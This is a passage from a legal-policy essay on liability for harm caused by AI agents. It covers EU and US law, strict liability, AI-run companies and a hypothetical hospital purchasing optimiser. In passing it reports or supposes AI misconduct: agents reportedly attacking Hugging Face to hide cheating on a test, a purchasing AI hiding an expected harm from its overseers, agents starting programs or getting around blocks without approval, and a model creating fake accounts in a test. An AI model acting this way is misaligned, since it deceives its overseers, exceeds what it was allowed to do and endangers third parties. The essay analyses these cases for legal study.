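A maker can rely on lack of foresight in only one defence, which requires proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, either when the product went on the market or while the maker still controlled it. The period of control matters for software because a company that keeps issuing updates usually keeps control. The company's own knowledge is irrelevant. In 1997, the EU's Court of Justice held under the old directive that the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. Member states may exclude the defence under certain conditions.

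An English case about infected blood, *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), suggests that this defence may not help the makers of AI agents much. Between 1988 and 1991, patients caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but for much of that time no test could tell them which bags. The judge rejected the defence because the risk was known, even though nobody could have found the virus in a particular bag. By the same reasoning, a developer who knows that agents sometimes deceive people could not use the defence on the ground that it was unable to find the particular deception in advance. However, English decisions do not bind EU courts, and the developer would describe the defect more narrowly. The court would then have to decide how broadly to describe it, as the courts did with the kind of harm in *Hughes* and *Doughty*.

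The directive's main weakness is that it covers a narrow range of claims. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not purely for business use, and the loss of data that they do not use professionally. A supplier who lost money because of an invented rival offer could not claim under it, and neither could Hugging Face or the company that ran the booking system. The directive applies to makers and, in some cases, importers and sellers, so a hospital that only uses a scheduling agent is not liable under it.

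A second measure, the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped with some of those other claims. Claimants would still have had to establish fault, but courts could have presumed that the fault led to the AI system's harmful output, and could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Each country's own law therefore still governs claims against deployers and claims for purely financial loss.

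### Two proposals in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. It would amend the hacking law so that people could be criminally and civilly liable for break-ins by agents that nobody had told to break in. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Chinese-language news report, describes the bill's main terms. A developer would be liable if it knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent it. The Attorney General and state attorneys general could bring cases against developers and operators.

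Under this rule, a developer would gain little by showing that nobody could have foreseen a particular attack, because what matters is whether it should have known that the agent could hack. Large developers test for that ability, so they would have to argue that their safeguards were reasonable. A small firm that builds a booking agent on someone else's model could more plausibly claim that it had no idea the agent could hack.

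The liability of operators, the people who put an agent to work, is less clear. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley's plan as making users liable for reckless deployment. According to 葉, the operator would have to know that the agent would recklessly cause damage. The difference matters because someone who runs an agent despite an obvious danger is reckless but may not know that it will do harm. The man who only wanted a place in a fitness class would probably not be liable under either version.

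"Should have known" is a negligence standard, and critics of *Luparello* objected to convicting people of serious crimes for negligence. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. The bill is still easier to defend than the *Luparello* rule, because a developer would be guilty only if it had failed to take reasonable precautions, which is its own fault rather than the agent's. Whether the punishment fits would depend on the sentence, since leaving out a safeguard is a serious failing but not the same wrong as deliberately breaking into a hospital's computers.

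Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act a few days later. The draft is meant to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. A developer could then be held liable even if it proved that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

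An older bill, the AI LEAD Act, falls between these two. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* summary, it would apply product liability to AI systems and allow private claimants and federal and state attorneys general to sue. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that a court could infer a design defect from an incident of a kind that ordinarily results from one, without proof of the specific defect. That resembles the EU's rule on obvious malfunctions. But developers would have to warn only of foreseeable risks, so foresight would still matter for claims about missing warnings.

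None of these three bills had become law by early December 2026. The table compares the two state and EU laws with the two newest proposals.

| Measure | Who may be liable | What the other side must prove | Does lack of foresight help? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 316 (California) | Those who developed, modified or used the AI | Whatever the underlying claim requires | Yes, but not as a plea that the AI acted by itself | In force |
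| Product Liability Directive (EU) | Mainly the maker | A defect, damage and a causal link | Only if the best available knowledge could not reveal the defect | Covers products marketed after 9 December |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (US) | Developers and operators | Developer: no reasonable safeguards, and that it knew or should have known of the hacking ability. Operator: recklessness, perhaps with knowledge | Not much for a developer who should have known that the agent could hack | Bill |
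| CLAIM Act (US) | Developers | Harm from the AI, but not carelessness | Very little | Draft |

### Should careful developers pay?

The case for strict liability starts with incentives. Negligence law encourages a developer to take reasonable precautions, but a developer that has taken them pays nothing for the harm that remains. The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1980 that an injurer in this position has no reason to consider that harm when deciding how much of the activity to do.

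Suppose releasing an agent would earn a developer $3 million. Unmonitored, the agent would do an expected $10 million of harm to outsiders. Monitoring costs $1 million and reduces the expected harm to $4 million. Under negligence, the developer pays for monitoring because a court would otherwise find it careless. It makes $2 million, and outsiders bear the remaining $4 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, the developer would also have to pay for that harm and would expect to lose $2 million, so it would not release the agent until it found a way to make the agent safer.

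The same figures can support the case against strict liability. Suppose the agent also produces $5 million of benefits for people who pay the developer nothing, perhaps by finding flaws in software that everyone uses. Society would now gain $3 million from the release (3 − 1 − 4 + 5), but a strictly liable developer would still lose $2 million and so would hold the agent back. This is the best version of the argument that strict liability deters innovation, and it is one of Ramakrishnan's reasons for preferring negligence. Its strength depends on how much of an agent's benefit goes to outsiders, which nobody can measure well.

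Politicians usually make a simpler argument. Senator Joni Ernst told the September hearing, "What we don't want to do is fall behind China." That objection applies to burdens on AI companies in general, including negligence claims, though less strongly to those.

Compensation is the other argument for strict liability. Someone has to bear the loss when an agent does harm that nobody could reasonably have prevented. The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) argues that the companies seeking vast revenues, rather than society, should bear that risk. Opponents think it is unfair to make a company pay for harm it could not have prevented, and doubt that doing so would prevent any harm. But the injured person could not have prevented it either, and did not choose to release the agent. Harms that no current precaution would prevent may also become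 preventable if liability gives companies a reason to pay for the research.

Unpredictability is a more serious problem for strict liability than unfairness. Yao warns that developers facing radically unpredictable liability may abandon useful products or move to places with weaker laws. Insurance would normally deal with this, but insurers need some idea of how often agents will do harm and how much it will cost. A catastrophe could also cost far more than a developer owns, and strict liability gives a company little extra reason to prevent harm beyond what it could pay. In a 2024 paper, Weil proposes requiring insurance and adding punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have become catastrophes.

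The two systems may differ less in practice than the debate suggests. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that a court can infer fault when a self-driving car runs a red light, without examining the software. A court could also infer fault when an agent breaks into a booking system, because that hardly ever happens if everyone has done their job properly. The inference is much weaker when the agent's act is not plainly wrong, as with a pricing program that learns to keep prices high. Calo adds that negligence law can still push companies to test better, as it has in computer security.

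Ohm's position is a compromise. He told the senators that the common law is flexible enough to handle many of these cases, and that the Federal Trade Commission could treat some of them as unfair or deceptive practices. LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, reports that he also wants Congress to let consumers sue developers and deployers under the hacking law, and to impose strict liability for serious physical injury or death from an AI-related cyber incident. (People can already bring civil claims under the hacking law, but they have to show a violation, which brings back the problem of intent.)

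This limited version of strict liability is attractive because it would cover the worst harms, which people are least able to protect themselves from, without making developers insure every business against every financial loss. The drawback is that Hugging Face would still have to prove negligence.

### Companies run by AI agents

All of these measures place liability on a human or an existing company, which is difficult when nobody can tell whose agent did what. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a scenario set in 2030 in which an AI agent offers to speed up your home internet. You accept, and it makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult other companies' models and send out a cluster of cheap agents to survey nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives because your home has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The cheap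 agents no longer exist, and no company will admit to running the one that approved the connection.

Arbel and colleagues argue that the law needs to connect each action of an AI agent to a human who could have controlled the agent, which they call thin identity. They think it must also be able to tell agents apart (thick identity), so that it can penalise the right one. They expect that holding humans liable will not be enough, because capable agents will sometimes do harm without asking or telling anyone.

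One proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which humans would own and AI agents would run. Like an ordinary company, it could own property, make contracts and be sued. Its owners would give a secure digital certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other agents. An action would count legally as the A-corp's only if it carried the certificate. Anyone harmed could then trace the action to the A-corp and its owners. The owners could also be liable if they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

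The A-corp's property is meant to make its agents behave. Agents need money and computing power to pursue any goal, and an A-corp that has to pay damages has less of both. Its managers would have a reason to take precautions and to give important permissions only to agents that share their goals. A-corps whose managers chose badly would run out of money and disappear. This mechanism doesn't require the agents to be conscious or to care about the law.

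An A-corp helps people harmed by unforeseen means because their claim no longer depends on what any human foresaw. The A-corp chose the method and has property to pay with, unlike CreatorBot or Huberman's "pure legal agent", which owns nothing. But the owner decides how much property the A-corp has. Someone who wanted to run a dangerous optimiser cheaply could put it in an A-corp with very little money, and claimants would again have to prove that the owner should have averted the harm. Minimum capital requirements or compulsory insurance would reduce this problem.

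The incentives could also backfire, because an agent that loses resources when a court finds that it did harm has a reason to hide harm as well as to avoid it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face partly because they expected to fail their test if anyone saw how they had cheated.

The certificate works well for contracts, since a bank or supplier can refuse to deal with an agent that does not present one, but the owner of a hacked booking system never gets that choice. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption would be insufficient and propose legal mandates. Even under a mandate, an agent could break into a computer without identifying itself.

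## Overseers who approve an optimiser they cannot predict

In the CreatorBot example, the user asked for a market report and never knew about the ScraperBots that copied the copyrighted material. Mukherjee and Chang analyse the case with a diagram in which arrows, weighted heavy, moderate or light, show how each party influenced the next. The developer's arrow is heavy if, for example, the developer rewarded CreatorBot mainly for gathering data quickly, its own testers had seen CreatorBot copy protected material, and its only safeguard was a simple list of banned sites. The user's arrow is light if the user asked for an ordinary report, but heavy if the user had read about CreatorBot's aggressive methods and told it to get around a competitor's access restrictions.

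The developer also let CreatorBot start other programs without telling the user. Mukherjee and Chang argue that a developer who hides sub-agents in this way cannot then blame the user for failing to stop them. That seems right, but the developer could easily have had CreatorBot ask whether it could start some helper programs to speed up the research. If the user had clicked "yes", a human would have approved the ScraperBots while knowing hardly anything more about them.

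### A search for cheaper hospital supplies

Suppose a group of twelve hospitals uses an AI system to run its purchasing. The system asks its two overseers, the head of purchasing and the chief pharmacist, for permission to start a search program. The program will try millions of combinations of supplier, order size and delivery time, and place the cheapest orders it finds. It may buy only approved products from approved suppliers, and it must never let a ward run out of anything. The system truthfully tells the overseers that nobody can list the orders in advance. They approve the request.

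Suppliers charge less for deliveries at three in the morning, so the program books a lot of them. The loading bays are unstaffed at that hour, and on hot summer nights refrigerated medicines stand in the heat until morning and lose much of their strength. The nurses who give them to patients can't see any difference. Several patients die before a doctor works out why treatments are failing. The program has kept within all its limits, because nobody thought to set one on delivery times.

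The group could not escape liability just because the medicines failed in an unexpected way. As in *Hughes*, the kind of harm was foreseeable, since bad supplies are an obvious danger to patients. The parties would dispute whether the group took reasonable care, which depends on how the program came to be running. The table gives five versions of the story. In each, a separate company developed the AI system and ordinary American law applies.

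| Version | Who probably has to pay | Who could be guilty of a crime | Who deserves blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| The overseers approved after a fair trial run | Perhaps nobody, because the group took reasonable care | Nobody | Nobody |
| The overseers approved without reading the request | The group, because its employees were careless at work | An overseer, but only if the lapse was gross | The overseers, and any manager who gave them no time to read |
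| The AI expected the harm and hid it | The developer, if proper testing would have exposed the deception. The group, if it ignored warning signs | Nobody, unless a human knew | Anyone who carelessly failed to detect the deception |
| The AI never asked | The group, if it carelessly left the AI able to start programs alone. The developer, if its approval step did not work | Nobody, unless a human saw a serious risk and let the program run | Whoever set the AI's permissions carelessly |
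| The approved program started another, which chose the night deliveries | The group, if it should have forbidden or watched for further programs. The developer, if its system concealed them | Nobody, unless a human saw a serious risk and let the program run | Whoever could have limited the new program and carelessly did not |

In the version where the program got a fair trial, two hospitals used it for six weeks in early spring while the chief pharmacist's staff tested samples of the medicines. The staff found nothing wrong because the nights were cold. The patients' lawyers would say that a careful group would have waited for summer, and a jury might agree. If it didn't, the patients might get nothing from the group, though in the European Union they could still sue the developer for supplying a defective product. Even a blameless group would owe the families an explanation, and under Porter's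 test, the purpose of the savings would also matter.

Overseers who approve a request without reading it have been careless, but the patients must also show that reading it would have made a difference. Here it probably would have, because the request mentioned delivery times, and a chief pharmacist who noticed them might well have asked who would put the medicines in the refrigerator at three in the morning. If the request had been 300 pages long and had mentioned deliveries once, the patients would do better to argue that a careful overseer would have sent it back. A prosecutor could hardly prove wilful blindness, because neither overseer thought harm was likely, but many states also punish people who cause a death through gross negligence.

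Suppose the AI's record of its own reasoning shows that it expected some medicines to spoil, and that it left this out of the request because the overseers might refuse. A human buyer who did that could go to prison, but the AI can't, and neither can overseers who knew nothing about it. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, list deception among the behaviours that can stop a delegator from supervising an AI system reliably. They also note that delegators who fail to take reasonable care in supervising can themselves be liable, so the AI's deception does not automatically protect the group from liability. Mukherjee and Chang would treat a warning in the system's logs as strong evidence that the deployer should have known of the danger. That is fair if the group could practically search the logs, but much less fair if only the developer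 could see them.

If the AI never asked for permission, the overseers have no approval to answer for, but the group may still be liable. Yao uses the term "autonomous drift" for an agent taking steps like this without asking its user to confirm them, and compares it to an employee's frolic. The comparison is a little generous to the group, since the program was cutting costs, as the group wanted. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that because directors have a duty to keep themselves informed, harm from agents nobody approved falls within what they ought to know about. Their argument concerns employees who use AI agents without permission, but it also covers a purchasing system that starts its own. The group's best defence would be that it had blocked the AI from starting programs and that the AI got around the block in a way no reasonable hospital would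 have expected. A less persuasive defence would be that the group had told the AI to ask first.

In the last version, the approved program starts a second program to arrange deliveries. The limits on the first program may not help here, because a program that only books lorries has no rules about medicines. According to Gabison and Xian, a delegator who carelessly chooses an AI agent may be liable for negligent selection, but if that agent picks other agents, the claim is more likely to be negligent supervision. This makes sense, because the overseers didn't choose the delivery program and could only have forbidden it or watched for it. Whether their approval covered the delivery program depends on what a reasonable overseer would have understood from the request.

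### What an approval changes

Overseers who approve an optimiser share in the decision to take the risk, so they must be able to justify that decision. Their approval is also evidence of what they knew. The patients keep their claims, because they approved nothing, and the approval doesn't excuse a defect in the developer's product. But it can shift responsibility for a known risk from those who proposed it to those who accepted it. If the developer had warned that the program might choose unsafe delivery times, and the group had gone ahead without setting a limit, the group would bear most of the fault.

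Doctors face a similar problem when they ask for a patient's consent. A patient who agrees to an operation can't know every movement the surgeon will make, but the consent is still valid if the patient understood what mattered. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), an obstetrician had not told a diabetic woman that there was a 9 or 10 per cent chance of her baby's shoulders getting stuck during birth. This happened, and the baby suffered severe disabilities. The UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about reasonable alternative treatments and material risks, meaning risks that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think significant. It added that doctors do not fulfil this duty by overwhelming a patient with technical information and collecting a signature.

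By this standard, the overseers did not need a list of the program's methods, but they did need to know:

- what the program was trying to achieve and how it scored success
- everything it could change, including things that seemed unimportant, such as delivery times
- what the tests had found, and how they differed from real use
- which harms the developer or the AI system already suspected
- what the group would lose by choosing a narrower search, or none
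- how quickly someone could stop the program, and whether it could start others.

An approval on this basis should cover the risks in the request and any others a careful overseer would have asked about, but not a risk the AI concealed, just as Montgomery had not accepted a risk nobody told her about. A general warning that the program may do unexpected things should count for very little, because it is true of every optimiser and so doesn't help an overseer distinguish a safe request from a dangerous one.

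The comparison with patients is limited because overseers risk other people's bodies rather than their own. A patient is free to choose foolishly, but overseers must both be well informed and take only reasonable risks.

### Overseers who can only take the blame

Companies can also use an approval to shift blame onto the person who gave it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the human nearest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, despite having had little control over it, and this protects the system and the company behind it.

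In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors brought no charges against Uber, although its software had failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian and its engineers had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Vasquez was partly at fault, since investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had assigned her to watch the road for long, monotonous hours, which people do badly.

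The head of purchasing could be in a worse position than Vasquez, who could at least brake. Suppose she gets sixty requests a day, can approve each with a click, and has to write a report whenever she refuses. Once a program is running, she cannot see its orders. Her approvals then create a record of human oversight without much actual oversight. This makes little difference to the patients' claims, because the group has to pay for its own carelessness as well as hers. But it would be unfair to dismiss her and do nothing else, because the people who designed the approval process had far more control.

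Overseers shouldn't be able to excuse themselves too easily, though. The overseer knew she could not check the requests but kept approving them, which let other people believe that somebody had checked. She could have told her managers this. It would help to know what happened when overseers refused requests, and the group's records should show how often they did so, how long they spent on each request and whether anyone overruled them. If she approved 6,000 requests in a hundred days and refused none, either the AI's proposals were remarkably good or she could not really refuse.

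### What a trial run is worth

If the overseers approved the program without a trial run, the patients could argue that a reasonable hospital group would have paid for one. The best-known American test of reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). The barge *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor after a tug's crew carelessly adjusted its mooring lines. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller holed it, and it sank. The barge's attendant had been away for 21 hours. If he had been aboard, he could have called for help in time to keep it afloat.

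Judge Learned Hand thought the barge's owner was partly at fault for the attendant's absence. Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of harm without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Failing to take the precaution is careless if B is less than P × L.

Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so their value depends on how much they reduce P. Overseers don't need to identify the harmful method to calculate how large a reduction would justify a precaution. Suppose a trial run would cost $100,000 and would guard against a loss of $50 million. The trial is worth running if it cuts the chance of the loss by more than 0.2 percentage points ($100,000 divided by $50 million), for example from 1 per cent to below 0.8 per cent.

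The overseers have to estimate the chance that the program will find a seriously harmful method and the chance that the trial would reveal it in time. Multiplying the two gives the reduction in risk.

| Chance of a harmful method | Chance that the trial reveals it | Reduction in risk | Expected loss prevented | Worth $100,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 1 percentage point | $500,000 | Yes |
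| 2% | 5% | 0.1 points | $50,000 | No |
| 0.5% | 50% | 0.25 points | $125,000 | Yes, just |
| 0.1% | 90% | 0.09 points | $45,000 | No |

A poor trial may therefore not be worth running even when the danger is considerable, though a better one might be. The trial in early spring could have caught many harmful methods, but it had almost no chance of catching medicines that spoil in the heat.

Past experience is a weaker guide to the chance of a harmful method than one might expect. If each run of a program has a 0.2 per cent chance of ending in disaster, there is about a 5 per cent chance that 1,500 runs will pass without one. So the group would need roughly 1,500 similar runs without a disaster before it could be fairly confident that the chance was below 0.2 per cent, and no $100,000 trial would be worth running if the chance were that low. Forty clean runs would rule out only a chance above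 about 7 per cent. Runs of an older, weaker model may not be similar enough to be good evidence about a new one.

The chance that a trial would reveal a problem is easier to measure. Someone could plant twenty harmful shortcuts, such as a supplier that sells expired gloves cheaply, in a simulation of the purchasing system and count how many the reviewers notice when the program takes them. If they notice twelve, the trial reveals about 60 per cent of problems like those. It probably reveals a smaller share of the problems that nobody thought to plant.

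Blycha and colleagues argue that agents have now exceeded their instructions in enough published cases that any deployer knows, or ought to know, that this can happen. They conclude that a responsible director could not authorise such an agent without limiting its authority and having a way to revoke it. That is a sensible minimum, but it doesn't settle how much testing to pay for.

After the deaths, the patients' lawyers would suggest a much cheaper precaution than a trial, such as a temperature sensor in every crate. It would easily pass Hand's test for this one danger. The overseers might reply that they could not have known to buy that device, and that guarding against every possible method would have cost more than the program saved. This reply is good where the danger was obscure, and it is the reason to concentrate on general precautions such as trials, gradual introduction and a way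 to stop the program. It is less convincing from a chief pharmacist, who knows what heat does to medicines.

Some general precautions are simple. In October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi's software misread the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Mukherjee and Chang point out that Waymo, a competitor, had a documented practice of bringing its cars to a safe stop after a collision. A rule that the car must then stay where it is would have kept it from dragging her, even if nobody had predicted the software's mistake. Similarly, the hospital group could have stopped the program from changing anything it had not been specifically allowed to change.

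Hand's formula requires putting a price on human lives, which many people find objectionable, and it ignores that the group keeps the savings while the patients bear the risk. Overseers who want the savings can also talk themselves into a low estimate of the danger. The formula is still useful if overseers have to write down their figures before the program starts, because other people can then challenge those figures.

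### Dividing the loss between overseer and developer

If both the group and the developer were careless, a jury may have to divide the loss between them. A jury made a similar division in *Benavides v. Tesla*, where a human was supposed to be supervising the machine. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot through Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the jury awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against the company.

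The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, used a camera to check that they were paying attention, and made the car brake for obstacles outside its lane. A purchasing system could similarly limit where the program may search, check that overseers have read the request, and stop automatically when something looks wrong.

In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups reply that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that braking for obstacles outside the lane can make a car stop for dangers that aren't there. They also fear that large verdicts will discourage companies from adding new safety technology. Their best point is that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features. Overseers who approve a request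 without reading it are careless too, but they don't override the program as McGee did, so the developer of a badly designed purchasing system might deserve a larger share of the responsibility than Tesla.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to overturn the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), listed the appeal as pending in August.

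Suppose a jury assigned 60 per cent of a $50 million loss to the hospital group for approving the program without reading it, and 40 per cent to the developer because its request form made delivery times easy to miss. The hospital group would owe $30 million and the developer $20 million. In some states the patients could collect the full amount from either defendant, which would then have to recover the other's share. The jury would assign no share to the AI, so if the AI hid the danger, the jury could take the deception into account only by asking which person or company should have prevented or detected it.

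### Whether the AI itself could have duties

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, want the law to place duties directly on capable AI agents. Developers of agents for high-stakes work, particularly in government, would have to design them to refuse to break the law for the people they serve. Each agent would be a "legal actor", which has duties but is not a legal person and need not have rights. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that we should blame the stabber and not the knife. But if a knife could detect that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, they think it would be reasonable to require it to.

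Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds a precedent for the idea in Spanish law, which already recognises entities without legal personality. O'Keefe and colleagues deny that it would relieve humans of responsibility, because developers and users would have a duty to make sure that their agents obeyed the law. They reply to the objection that an AI has no mind, and so cannot intend anything, by arguing that courts could look for a functional equivalent of intention in its behaviour.

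*Law-Following AI 4* (Cullen 2022), an earlier post by O'Keefe, explains why making the user pay is not enough. An AI that aims only to protect its user from liability can do so by obeying the law or by hiding its violations. An AI that aims to obey the law gains nothing by hiding them, because concealment doesn't make an illegal act legal. The post adds that an AI able to estimate its user's liability must already be able to judge what the law requires, so it would be simpler to have it follow the law directly. Having the AI follow the law is a good answer to the version in which the purchasing AI conceals the danger. It would do nothing in the version with a fair trial, where nobody broke the law, and it would not compensate any patients.

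Developers already give their models rules of this kind. Under *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), Anthropic's Claude models should not undermine human oversight, should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive" anyone they deal with, and should not take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even if someone asks them to. A purchasing AI that followed these rules would have told the overseers about the heat. Under the constitution, a Claude model that directs others acts as their user or operator, and it should treat what they send back as information rather than instructions. A sub-agent therefore can't extend its own authority by telling the model above it what to do.

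OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, whose February 2025 version, quoted by O'Keefe and colleagues, tells models to comply with applicable laws. The September 2025 version added that a model working independently should keep to an agreed scope, which covers the sub-goals it may pursue, the side effects it may cause and when it must stop and ask. Under that rule, the purchasing AI should not start a search program, or let that program start another, unless the agreed scope allows it.

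These documents state what the developers intend. Askell and Carlsmith accept that Claude may not always live up to the constitution, and the fake accounts that Mythos 5 created during the UK AI Security Institute's test were deceptive. Patients could not sue a developer merely for failing to achieve what such a document describes, although a court might treat the document as evidence of the precautions the developer thought possible.

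The purchasing AI can read a statute or a constitution, but the search program it starts may be a few hundred lines of code for comparing prices, and nobody can usefully tell that code to obey the law. Any legal duty would have to fall on the AI that started the program, and it would be much the same as the overseers' duty to set sensible limits, test the program and check what it is doing.
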